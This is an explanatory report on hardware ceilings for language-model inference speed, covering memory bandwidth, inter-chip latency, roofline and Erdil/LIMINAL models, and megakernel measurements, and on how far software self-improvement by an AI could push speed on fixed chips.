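# Hardware limits on AI inference speed, and whether software self-improvement can exhaust them

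## What does it mean for hardware to cap an AI system's speed?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. The chips that run the model can each do only so many calculations, read only so much data from memory and exchange only so many messages with neighbouring chips per second. Those rates cap how fast any given model can run.

The cap matters for self-improving AI. Suppose an AI system that is good at programming rewrites its own software and now runs twice as fast. It can do twice as much programming in a day, so it finds the next speed-up sooner, and the one after that sooner still. In theory the speed-ups could accumulate very quickly, but the system is still running on the same chips, with the same limits. What stops the process, and how far it gets first, depends a good deal on which kind of speed is meant.

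### How a language model produces text

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed during inference. Current models have hundreds of billions to several trillion of them, according to *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing AI algorithms and chips together. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token answer therefore takes about 300 runs, called passes.

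A model that reprocesses the whole text to choose each new token repeats most of its work. To choose token 1,000, it would process the previous 999 tokens, even though it had just processed 998 of them to choose token 999. Practical systems avoid this by saving two sets of intermediate results for earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a KV cache and reading them back at each step. In the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, the work for a text of n tokens grows in proportion to n with the cache and to n² without it, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. For 1,000 tokens, that is roughly a 500-fold difference.

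The cache also takes up memory, and the chips have to keep reading it. The textbook's example is LLaMA 2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. Its parameters take up 26 gigabytes and its cache for one text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7, so the caches for four such texts need more memory than the model itself.

Prompts and answers put very different loads on the chips. An article in ACM Queue describes how the chips can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel in a single step, since they all exist before the model starts. Decoding, the stage that produces the output, goes one token at a time because the model needs each token to compute the next. Google researchers Ma and Patterson point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that reasoning models make the wait much longer because they write a long sequence of "thoughts"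 before the final answer.

This order comes from the design of the models, not from the chips. Ma and Patterson also describe diffusion models, which generate a rough version of the whole output at once and then refine it over several rounds.

### Serial speed and throughput

Serial speed is the number of tokens per second in a single stream of output. It is the speed one user sees, and it determines how long an AI takes to finish one chain of reasoning. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second across all the streams a machine serves. Batch size is the number of streams the model processes together in one pass.

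The two can move in opposite directions. How To Scale Your Model gives best-case theoretical figures for a version of LLaMA 2-13B with a smaller KV cache, running on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips:

| Batch size | Time per pass | Serial speed | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 ms | 240 tokens/s | 240 tokens/s |
| 8 | 5.6 ms | 179 tokens/s | 1,429 tokens/s |
| 64 | 17.0 ms | 59 tokens/s | 3,757 tokens/s |

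Running 64 streams at once instead of one raises the machine's total output nearly 16 times but makes each stream four times slower. A 300-token answer takes 1.25 seconds alone and about 5 seconds alongside 63 others. In those 5 seconds the machine finishes 64 answers, which would take 80 seconds to write one after another.

imec's *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip-research centre, gives the reason. One reading of the weights serves every stream in the batch, but each stream brings its own KV cache, and the chips have to read all of them.

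"Ten times faster" can mean that an AI runs one train of thought at ten times the pace, or that it runs ten times as many at the old pace. The difference matters for a self-improving AI because ten copies can try out ten ideas in parallel, but they do little to speed up a problem in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

### What the chips run out of

The rates that matter are arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and communication between chips. Engineers measure arithmetic speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation (a FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second.

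A TPU v5e can perform about 197 trillion operations and read about 820 billion bytes per second, which is 240 operations per byte. Decoding a single stream uses only one operation per byte, because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time while the chip reads weights from memory. Chip development has widened this gap. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

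*A3C3* describes the problem as having to read all the model's weights from memory for every token. That is right for "dense" models, which use all their weights each time, but it overstates the reading needed for a mixture of experts. This design splits parts of the model into many blocks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts. Such a model reads far fewer bytes per token than its size suggests, at least when it serves a single stream, though the machine still has to hold the whole model in memory.

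Communication between chips limits speed because a big model does not fit on one chip. Engineers split it across several, which must repeatedly swap partial results for each token. The messages are small, so Ma and Patterson argue that the delay on each message matters more than how much data the links can carry. The time chips spend waiting for one another's partial results is called synchronisation latency. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on decoding, adds memory capacity to these limits. Although capacity is not a rate, it determines how many chips a model needs and how many streams fit on them.

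A specified computation on a specified machine has a greatest possible speed, called the hardware ceiling. For a single stream, this is roughly the machine's memory bandwidth divided by the number of bytes each pass must read. A system's utilisation is the share of the ceiling it reaches.

### Three ways for software to speed a model up

Software can make a model faster in three ways that are easy to confuse. A restaurant kitchen with one stove is a fair comparison.

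An execution gain comes from running the same computation closer to the top speed the hardware allows. The cook follows the same recipe but chops the onions while the pan heats, so the stove never stands empty. In an inference system, a programmer could get the chip to fetch the next weights while it is still multiplying by the current ones. How To Scale Your Model warns that its theoretical figures assume perfect overlap, which real compilers (the programs that translate code into chip instructions) fall short of.

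Work reduction means needing fewer operations, bytes or sequential passes per token. A KV cache, for example, stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute them for each new token.

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Here the cook finds a new recipe that makes an equally good soup with half the time on the stove. In AI this typically means a newly trained model. If better training methods let a 13-billion-parameter model match an older one with 130 billion, each token takes about a tenth as much computation.

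Hardware directly limits only the execution gain. If a system already runs at 40% of its ceiling, rewriting the same computation can make it at most 2.5 times faster. Work reduction raises the ceiling by changing the computation. With LLaMA 2-13B's original KV cache, a batch of eight streams needs at least 12.1 milliseconds per pass on the eight Google chips. With the smaller cache, the minimum falls to 5.6 milliseconds on the same chips. Algorithmic progress goes further by replacing the model. A given ability may well require some minimum amount of work, but the chip's specifications don't show what that minimum is.

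### Early versions of the recursive claim

The idea of machines improving themselves at an accelerating pace is much older than language models, and early writers on the subject mostly assumed that new hardware would be available.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that a machine might improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". He expected computers to reach a pulse rate about a million times the brain's, but doubted that this would be enough. The brain does an enormous number of things at once, and an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He also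 thought it fairly probable that, once someone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, doubling the cost would be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

Twenty years later Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the process into equations. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, counting humans and equivalent machines together and starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on AI machines. Then:

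dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, spending adds machine researchers, and each dollar buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, with A chosen so that the original human community would halve the cost every four years. Under these two equations, c goes to infinity in a finite time. This takes about four and a half years if a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), and about eleven years at a tenth of that spending.

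Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his equations produced. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have broken down, and that the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had become cheaper only through a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and the expectation that more would be discovered was only faith based on past performance.

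The equations have no term for software, which matters more for the puzzle about fixed chips. If R is zero, meaning that nobody buys more machines, c stays at 1 forever, however cheap computing becomes. The essay lists a self-improving program as a milestone, but the runaway growth it describes doesn't depend on one. It also notes that two early AI programs, the General Problem Solver and Eurisko, had not managed to improve their own methods.

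In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and human-level AIs take over the design of processors. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. Chalmers conceded that physics rules out the infinite version, but held that speed might still go far beyond the human level. He also observed that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of resources such as energy. Each doubling, however, requires manufacturing a new processor, so the sequence never starts if the chips are held fixed.

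Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that matches the full range of human mental abilities and works at a far higher speed. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the hardware argument: digital components run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Ratios like these are a poor guide to a language model's serial speed. In the example above, LLaMA 2-13B needs 4.2 milliseconds per token. A processor running at two billion cycles a second completes about eight million cycles in that time, and spends nearly all of them waiting for memory. Bostrom expected extra speed to come largely from faster computers, or from more of them where the program allows. He also described a possible "hardware overhang", in which enough computers to run many copies at great speed already exist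 when someone writes human-level software. This possibility is closer to the puzzle, because the room for growth is then in machines people already own.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explicitly separates a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software, from loops in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them. The paper defines "software" broadly to include training algorithms, data, refinements after training and better ways to use computation at run time. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so a tenfold algorithmic gain counts the same as ten times the chips.

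The loops also run at different paces. Davidson and colleagues estimate that building a new chip factory takes years, replacing the existing stock with a new chip design takes many months, and training a new frontier model takes about three months. Algorithmic progress that needs a new model is delayed by that training time. Execution gains take effect as soon as the new code runs, so they are the obvious place for a self-improving AI to start and the first place it would reach the hardware ceiling.

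## How fast can a given model run on a given machine?

Engineers find a hardware ceiling by counting the operations a computation needs and the bytes it must move, then dividing each total by the rate at which the machine can handle it. The longer of the two times sets the ceiling. This is nearly the whole method for a single chip. With several chips, engineers must also add the time the chips spend waiting for one another, which is where published ceilings start to differ.

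Our example is a dense model with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, like Meta's Llama 3 70B, stored at 8 bits (one byte) per weight. It runs on H100s, NVIDIA chips released in 2022. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from it and can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

### The roofline model

The usual tool for comparing the two times is the roofline model. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use it to compare chips of every kind. In symbols:

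attainable FLOP/s = min(C, B × I)

Here C is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth and I is the arithmetic intensity, meaning the number of operations performed per byte read. Plotted against intensity, attainable speed rises and then levels off at C, forming the shape of a roof, hence the name. It levels off at I = C/B, called the ridge point, which is about 600 operations per byte for an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic.

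With one-byte weights, decoding a single stream has an intensity of 2 operations per byte, so it can use only about a third of one percent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Reading a prompt has a much higher intensity and can get close to that peak.

### One chip

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, turns this into a time. For a dense model on one chip, with short texts:

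time per pass = max( p·N / B , 2·N·b / C )

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter and b the batch size. The first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the time for the arithmetic. Assuming the chip does both at once, the total time is the larger of the two.

For one stream of the 70-billion-parameter model, reading 70 billion bytes takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, 140 billion operations, takes 0.07 milliseconds. The ceiling is therefore about 48 tokens/s, and a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed but the same memory would have the same ceiling. More bandwidth raises it. At the bandwidths that Patel and Singh list, the ceiling is 69 tokens/s for NVIDIA's H200, 105 for Google's Ironwood TPU and 114 for NVIDIA's newer B200.

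Smaller models show the same imbalance. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights on an A100, NVIDIA's chip from the generation before the H100. Memory bandwidth limits a single stream to about 145 tokens/s, while the chip's arithmetic speed would allow on the order of 10,000.

Batching puts the idle arithmetic units to work. In Erdil's formula the first term doesn't depend on b, while the second grows with it, and the two are equal when

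b* = p·C / (2·B)

This comes to about 300 streams on the H100. The number of parameters cancels out, so the break-even batch is the same for a dense model of any size. Up to that point, adding streams doesn't slow a pass. With 300 streams, a pass still takes 21 milliseconds but produces 300 tokens, which is about 14,000 tokens/s in total. Beyond that, each extra stream slows all the others and adds nothing to throughput, so Erdil advises sending further requests to another machine.

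A single H100 could not do this with texts of ordinary length, because it must also store the KV cache, which the formula leaves out. The weights fill 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes. According to Patel and Singh, the cache for a model of this shape takes about 1.3 gigabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens, so only seven such streams fit in the remaining 10 gigabytes. Even if all 300 fit, the chip would have to read about 400 gigabytes of cache in every pass, nearly six times as much as the weights.

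### Why adding chips stops helping

Eight H100s have eight times the bandwidth of one, but whether a single stream runs faster depends on how the engineers divide the model among them. If they put ten of the 80 layers on each chip, a token still has to go through the chips one after another, with only one chip working on it at a time. This arrangement raises throughput but not serial speed.

Engineers make one stream faster with tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices inside each layer across all eight chips so that they work on the same layer at once. Each chip then reads 8.75 gigabytes per token instead of 70, and the read takes 2.6 milliseconds. If nothing else took any time, the model would run at 383 tokens/s.

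But when a matrix multiplication is split between chips, each chip has only part of a sum. The chips have to add these parts and share the totals before the next multiplication can begin. This exchange is an all-reduce, the most common of the group operations that engineers call collectives. A standard layer contains four multiplications that have to happen in order (two for attention, two in the feed-forward part), so Erdil counts four all-reduces per layer, or 320 per token in the example.

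Earlier theory neglected these waits. Erdil cites a 2022 argument by Jacob Steinhardt, which implies that using eight times as many chips would make a model four times faster at half the utilisation, and that this step could be repeated indefinitely. Erdil explains that nobody serves models that way because the delay of an all-reduce grows with the number of chips taking part.

In the simplest version of Erdil's model, the chips sit in a ring and a message takes about one microsecond to reach the next chip. A ring of R chips needs 2(R − 1) such hops: one trip round to add up the parts and another to hand out the totals. With many chips it pays to cut the matrices both lengthwise and crosswise, in which case each all-reduce involves only about √n of the n chips. The time per token for a single stream is then

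t = 2·L·r·h·(√n − 1) + p·N / (n·B)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of all-reduces per layer and h the delay per hop. The second term shrinks as chips are added and the first one grows. For the 70-billion-parameter model this gives:

| H100 chips | Reading weights | Waiting | Serial speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0 | 48 tokens/s |
| 8 | 2.6 ms | 1.2 ms | 264 tokens/s |
| 16 | 1.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 310 tokens/s |
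| 32 | 0.7 ms | 3.0 ms | 275 tokens/s |
| 128 | 0.2 ms | 6.6 ms | 148 tokens/s |

A single stream runs fastest on 16 H100s, and it would run slower on 128 than on eight.

### The fastest possible speed and the square-root rule

Setting the derivative of t to zero gives the best number of chips and the shortest possible time per token:

n* = ( p·N / (L·r·h·B) )^(2/3)

t_min = 3·(L·r·h)^(2/3)·(p·N/B)^(1/3) − 2·L·r·h

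If n* is below one, a single chip is best. Erdil's own figures use 16-bit weights, which double the amount of data to be read. Erdil's maximum speeds are 966 tokens/s on 11 H100s for Llama 3 8B, 234 tokens/s on 26 H100s for Llama 3 70B, and 86 tokens/s on 79 H100s for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

For large models the last term of t_min hardly matters. The first term depends on waiting time to the power of 2/3 and on reading time to the power of only 1/3, so doubling the memory bandwidth raises the top speed by about 26%, while halving the delay per hop raises it by 59%. The one-chip formula would suggest the reverse. Erdil finds some support for this result in the chips made by Groq, which have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Services running on them were generally only two to three times faster than the fastest ones on NVIDIA chips, which is roughly in line with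 the cube root of 24, or 2.9.

The formula also implies that time per token rises with the square root of a dense model's size, so a model with 100 times the parameters should be about ten times slower. The number of layers, L, grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters, N, so L^(2/3) contributes N^(1/6), which multiplied by N^(1/3) makes N^(1/2). Google researchers measured best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Starting from the first figure, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil warns against making too much of the match, since the formula leaves out several effects that seem to cancel out.

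The rule assumes that the operator can choose the number of chips freely. On one chip, time is proportional to size. Under the rule, shrinking a self-improving AI's model speeds up a single chain of reasoning by less than it first appears. Suppose algorithmic progress gives the same ability with a tenth of the parameters. At the best number of chips, each copy then runs only about 3.2 times faster, but it also uses about 3.2 times fewer chips. Running more copies on the freed chips can raise total output tenfold.

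### Adding the delays of real software

One microsecond per hop is optimistic, since starting an all-reduce takes time too. For the full version of the model, Erdil took delays from the source code of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between chips. Within one server, an all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds to start, plus 1.2 for each additional chip. Each doubling of the number of servers involved adds another 10 microseconds. For every multiplication, the chip also takes about 4 microseconds to launch a kernel, a small program for that one task.

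On eight chips in one server, these figures give 9 microseconds for an all-reduce, or 13 including the kernel. This happens 320 times per token, which adds up to 4.2 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes another 2.6 milliseconds, for a total of 6.8 milliseconds per token, or 148 tokens/s. About three-fifths of that time goes to delays. Erdil also assumes that real programs get no more than 75% of the advertised memory bandwidth, which would lower the speed to about 131 tokens/s.

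More chips barely help at this point. Erdil's program, which also tests other ways of dividing the work, gives a maximum of 152 tokens/s for this 8-bit model, on 24 H100s. Better chips don't help much either. The corresponding maximum for the older A100 is 132 tokens/s, so the H100's serial speed is 15% higher, with about 64% more bandwidth and several times the 8-bit arithmetic speed.

### One fast stream or many slower ones

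All of these figures are for a machine serving a single stream, which is an extravagant way to use eight H100s. Erdil's equations show what happens when the same eight chips serve more of them, with 4,096 tokens of text in each stream and full memory bandwidth:

| Batch size | Time per pass | Serial speed | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 ms | 146 tokens/s | 146 tokens/s |
| 8 | 7.3 ms | 137 tokens/s | 1,100 tokens/s |
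| 64 | 11.1 ms | 90 tokens/s | 5,750 tokens/s |
| 256 | 24.2 ms | 41 tokens/s | 10,600 tokens/s |

Going from one stream to eight barely slows generation, because the chips were mostly waiting and eight streams can share one wait. Further increases slow it more. At a batch size of 256, the chips read nearly five times as many bytes of cache as of weights, and the messages between chips are long enough that their size adds to the delay, as well as their number. Erdil finds that, because of this effect of message size, fast services should often run batches well below the break-even size.

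Where a company settles on this curve depends on its customers. Erdil assumes in one calculation that customers value each token in proportion to the cube of its speed, and that an H100 costs $2 an hour. Under these assumptions, the best way to serve Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights is on eight H100s at a batch size of 127, which gives each user 69 tokens/s at $0.52 per million tokens. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving*, interactive services typically aim for only 10 to 20 tokens/s (50 to 100 milliseconds per token).

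An AI system doing its own research faces the same choice. Eight H100s could run one copy at 146 tokens/s or 256 copies at 41 tokens/s each. The single copy would complete a chain of reasoning 3.6 times faster, but the machine would produce almost 99% fewer tokens in total.

### LIMINAL's higher ceiling

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, asked the same question and got much higher speeds. This NVIDIA study is an earlier version of *LIMINAL*, and its formula is almost the same as Erdil's:

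time per token = max(arithmetic, reading) + waiting

The calculation uses the machine's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and delay per collective, along with the number of operations, bytes and collectives the model needs. Davies and colleagues deliberately leave out software overheads, partly because engineers work hard to remove them. They also assume that chips can fetch data from memory ahead of time almost perfectly.

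They count three collectives per layer and allow 0.2 microseconds for each on groups of fewer than 16 chips. The 240 collectives in the 70-billion-parameter example then take 0.05 milliseconds in total. Reading the weights takes another 2.6 milliseconds, so eight H100s reach about 375 tokens/s, 2.5 times the speed with Erdil's delays.

The paper's own results are for a hypothetical chip based on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. On 128 of these chips, Meta's Llama 3 405B reaches 776 tokens/s with 4,000 tokens of text and 743 with 128,000. For groups this large, the delay per collective is 1.5 microseconds. Because Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, these delays take up about 0.57 of the 1.3 milliseconds needed per token. The delay stays at 1.5 microseconds however many chips are added, so the paper's performance model, unlike Erdil's, has no best number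 of chips. Davies and colleagues stop at 128 on the grounds that larger groups would take too long to synchronise.

They then considered faster memory, including layers stacked on top of the chip (30 TB/s), memory built into the chip itself (117 TB/s) and a single wafer-sized chip (2,250 TB/s). With these, large models could run at 1,500 to 2,800 tokens/s even with 128,000 tokens of text. The wafer has 75 times the bandwidth of the stacked memory, yet both fall within this range because once reading is fast enough, nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting.

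This explains the paper's best-known claim, that reaching 10,000 tokens/s will require algorithmic advances. At that speed, each token must be generated in 100 microseconds. Llama 3 405B needs 378 collectives per token, so each would have to finish in 0.26 microseconds, even if reading memory and doing arithmetic took no time. At 1.5 microseconds each, the collectives alone would limit the model to about 1,760 tokens/s, even with infinitely fast memory. Davies and colleagues conclude that going further will require smaller models, shorter texts or ways to generate more tokens in parallel. These all change the computation, so they don't count as execution gains.

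Most of the paper's estimates changed little in later versions. *Serving Intelligence*, a talk by co-author Sankaralingam, gives 780 tokens/s for Llama 3 405B on 128 chips and 381 for the 70-billion-parameter model on eight, both very close to the earlier results for long texts. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3, however, rose from about 660 tokens/s to 2,400 on 128 chips and from 52 to 522 on eight, with no change in hardware. The first version's equations assumed that a single stream reads all of the model's weights for each token, although a mixture of experts uses only some of them. The new eight-chip estimate is consistent with reading only the 61 billion active parameters listed in the talk.

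The estimated speed at which new algorithms become necessary has also changed. Sankaralingam puts 5,000 tokens/s within reach of established technology and says 50,000 to 100,000 would need new algorithms. The 5,000 figure is for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with only about 5 billion active parameters. The later abstract of *LIMINAL* refers to major gains "beyond 10,000" tokens per second. The threshold is best read as approximate and heavily dependent on the model. For a dense model the size of Llama 3 405B, the limit is far lower, based on the arithmetic above.

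*LIMINAL* reports a mean absolute error of 7.6% against language models running on existing hardware. The first version did much worse in a small test. Davies and colleagues predicted that one multiplication from Llama 3 405B would take 146 microseconds on an H100, but measured 736. They attributed much of the fivefold gap to software, including kernel launch time and poor prefetching of data. The later 7.6% figure is good evidence for the formula but weaker evidence for any particular ceiling, because the user has to supply the delay per collective.

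### Which delays are the right ones?

On eight H100s, both calculations start from the same chips and the same bytes. The difference lies entirely in the delays:

| Time per token | Erdil's delays | Delays of Davies and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 2.61 ms | 2.61 ms |
| Starting all-reduces | 2.18 ms | none |
| Exchanging messages | 0.70 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Launching kernels | 1.28 ms | none |
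| Total | 6.77 ms | 2.66 ms |
| Serial speed | 148 tokens/s | 376 tokens/s |

Whether each all-reduce takes 9 microseconds or 0.2 matters much more than how many there are. Counting three per layer instead of four would only raise Erdil's figure to about 175 tokens/s.

Recent measurements fall in between. *flash-comm* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) reports that a complete all-reduce of one kilobyte on H100s takes 2.54 microseconds. With that figure instead of Erdil's 9 microseconds, the example runs at about 213 tokens/s, or 292 if software can also eliminate the kernel delays. These speeds are slightly too high, because the model's messages are at least 16 kilobytes.

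So software is the reason Erdil's delays were too long for an H100. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) showed this directly on four of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips. A standard NCCL method took 11.0 microseconds for a small all-reduce, while the paper's new program took 2.37 microseconds on the same chips.

Much of the saving came from removing barriers. In a barrier, every chip signals that its data is ready and then waits until it has received the signals from all the others. Each barrier takes more than a microsecond, and many all-reduce programs use two. Shen and colleagues avoid them by attaching a small marker to the data, so the receiving chip can detect when each piece has arrived. Another of their methods fills the receiving memory with a value that should never occur in real results, and the chip waits for that value to change. Wang and colleagues use similar methods.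 On H100s they timed a barrier on its own at 2.66 microseconds, slightly longer than the whole one-kilobyte all-reduce.

Software can't reduce the delay to 0.2 microseconds, though. Shen and colleagues report that their programs come within 7% of the hardware's lower bound. If that holds for the 2.37-microsecond result, the bound on four GB200s is about 2.2 microseconds, eleven times the delay that Davies and colleagues assume. The 0.2-microsecond figure comes from other kinds of chips with very fast links, so using it here means assuming better hardware. With 2.2 microseconds per all-reduce and no kernel delays, the example would reach about 300 tokens/s, twice the speed with Erdil's delays. All of that difference is an execution gain.

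Some of this gain has already reached widely used software. NVIDIA reports that new kernels in NCCL cut the delay for small messages by up to a factor of nine. *LLM Inference Beyond a Single Node* (2025) describes a method for all-reduce between servers that has 1.9 to 3.6 times less delay than NCCL for messages of 128 kilobytes to 2 megabytes. Shorter delays also make it worthwhile to use more chips, about 1.6 times as many in Erdil's simple formula if the delay per hop is halved.

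On large machines, more of the disagreement is about hardware. With Erdil's delays, Llama 3 405B on 128 chips would reach only about 57 tokens/s, against the 776 that Davies and colleagues calculate. Erdil's figures are for 16 servers with eight chips each, and messages between servers are slow. Davies and colleagues assume a network that can synchronise all 128 chips in 1.5 microseconds, which new software could not give Erdil's servers.

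The choice of delays also matters much less when a machine runs many streams. At a batch size of 256, replacing Erdil's fixed delays with those of Davies and colleagues raises the example's serial speed only from 41 to about 50 tokens/s.

Both papers also assume that the software reads no weights while a chip waits for messages. Erdil points out that chips could use this time to load the next weights into their on-chip cache, but leaves this out for simplicity. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of this cache and could read about 7 megabytes during a wait of 2.2 microseconds, so there is plenty of room. If this worked perfectly, the waits would add no time, and the eight chips would run at 383 tokens/s, the full speed that their memory bandwidth allows. This is hard in practice. When NVIDIA engineers ran Google's Gemma 2 model on eight H100s, all-reduces took about 23% of the decoding time, and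 the engineers could not overlap them with the work before or after.

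## How close do real systems come to the ceiling?

On a single chip, one stream can run no faster than the chip can read the model from memory. Real systems reach about a fifth to four-fifths of this ceiling, depending mostly on the chip and the software.

### An ordinary program on four chips

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on four NVIDIA chips, from the cheap L4 to the H100. Each model ran a single stream with 16-bit weights and between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens of text. Four of the 48 combinations of model, chip and text length ran out of memory on the L4, leaving 44. For each, Chen calculated how long it would take to read the weights and KV cache at the chip's advertised bandwidth, then divided this by the median time the chip took per token.

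| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Utilisation, Qwen at 2,048 tokens | Range over all models and lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 81% | 35–81% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 72% | 34–72% |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 31% | 19–42% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 27% | 19–31% |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4, but it ran Qwen only 3.7 times as fast, at 59 tokens/s against 16. The lowest figures in each range come from the longest texts. They make the L4 look somewhat worse than it is, because the calculation counts only bytes, and attention arithmetic on long texts also takes noticeable time on a slow chip.

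Chen suspected that the fast chips were losing time to kernel launches. One pass through Qwen takes about 280 kernels, and the computer's main processor has to launch each one. A launch takes about the same time for any chip, so launches take up a larger share of a fast chip's time. CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature, can record the whole sequence of kernels and replay it with a single launch. Chen decided in advance that a speed-up below 1.15 on the H100, or above 1.15 on the L4, would count against the explanation. Across ten sessions, CUDA Graphs made the H100 1.26 times faster, cutting the time per token from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds. The L4 became only 1.03 times faster. An earlier draft reported a 1.72-times speed-up for the H100, based on one session with an unusually slow baseline.

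The test does not establish Chen's conclusion that launch overhead is the main constraint on the H100 with short texts. Reading the data should take 4.6 milliseconds, so the ordinary program was losing about 10 milliseconds per token, and CUDA Graphs recovered only 3 of them. Even with the launch overhead removed, the H100 reached just 39% of its ceiling.

All of these figures are for an ordinary software stack. Chen used standard PyTorch, the usual programming library for AI research, on rented cloud machines. Companies that serve models to the public generally use dedicated inference engines, which perform better, and specialists can do better still.

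### One kernel instead of a hundred

Much of the remaining time is lost between kernels, on the chip itself. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky et al., 2025) studied this with a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, running a single stream with 16-bit weights and a 32-token prompt. On an H100, the popular inference engines vLLM and SGLang used at most half of the memory bandwidth, even with CUDA Graphs.

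These engines split each pass into about a hundred kernels. An H100 contains 132 small processors, and normally none of them can start on the next kernel until all of them have finished the current one, so any that finish early sit idle. The new kernel then has to set up and fetch its first weights before it can calculate anything. In a small model, each kernel is so short that these pauses take up a large part of the total time.

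The Stanford group merged the entire pass into a single "megakernel". Each processor works through its own list of small instructions and starts loading weights for the next instruction while it finishes the current one. Because the fast memory beside each processor is tiny, the program now has to track which parts are free to receive new weights. It also needs counters to make sure no instruction starts before its inputs exist, which the boundaries between kernels would otherwise guarantee.

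The megakernel used 78% of the H100's bandwidth. Running the same model at the same precision, it was more than 1.5 times faster than SGLang and almost 2.5 times faster than vLLM, so the whole speedup came from better execution.

On a B200, which has more than twice the bandwidth, the group reached only about half of the theoretical 3,000 passes per second. Each pass took roughly 600 microseconds, but the processors spent only 30 of those waiting for weights, so even reading weights instantly would have made this program only about 5% faster. The processors spent another 250 microseconds handing over activations, the intermediate results that one instruction writes to memory and the next one reads back. Each such trip takes about half a microsecond, regardless of the chip's bandwidth. The bandwidth ceiling is quite a loose upper bound for a small model on a fast chip, and software may not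 be able to close all of the gap.

Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes a megakernel that does the same for a larger model in a working server. The model is a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active for each token. With 8,000 tokens of context, each pass reads about 7.1 gigabytes, which sets a ceiling of roughly 470 tokens/s on one H100. In Cohere's own tests, vLLM ran a single stream at 185 tokens/s (39% of the ceiling) and the new engine reached 292 (62%). Both used 16-bit weights, so this too was an execution gain.

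The order of the tasks mattered a lot. Finishing all the attention work before starting on the experts reduced speed by 19%, although the output was the same. Cohere can't fully explain why one order is faster than another, and chose its schedule by trying several.

The advantage shrinks when the chip is busier. At a batch size of eight, with the model's real pattern of expert use, the engine was 1.32 times as fast as vLLM. It was 1.14 times as fast when a simulation spread the tokens evenly over all the experts, which gives the chip more work and leaves fewer gaps to fill. In end-to-end server tests, which include reading prompts, it was 1.25 to 1.41 times as fast.

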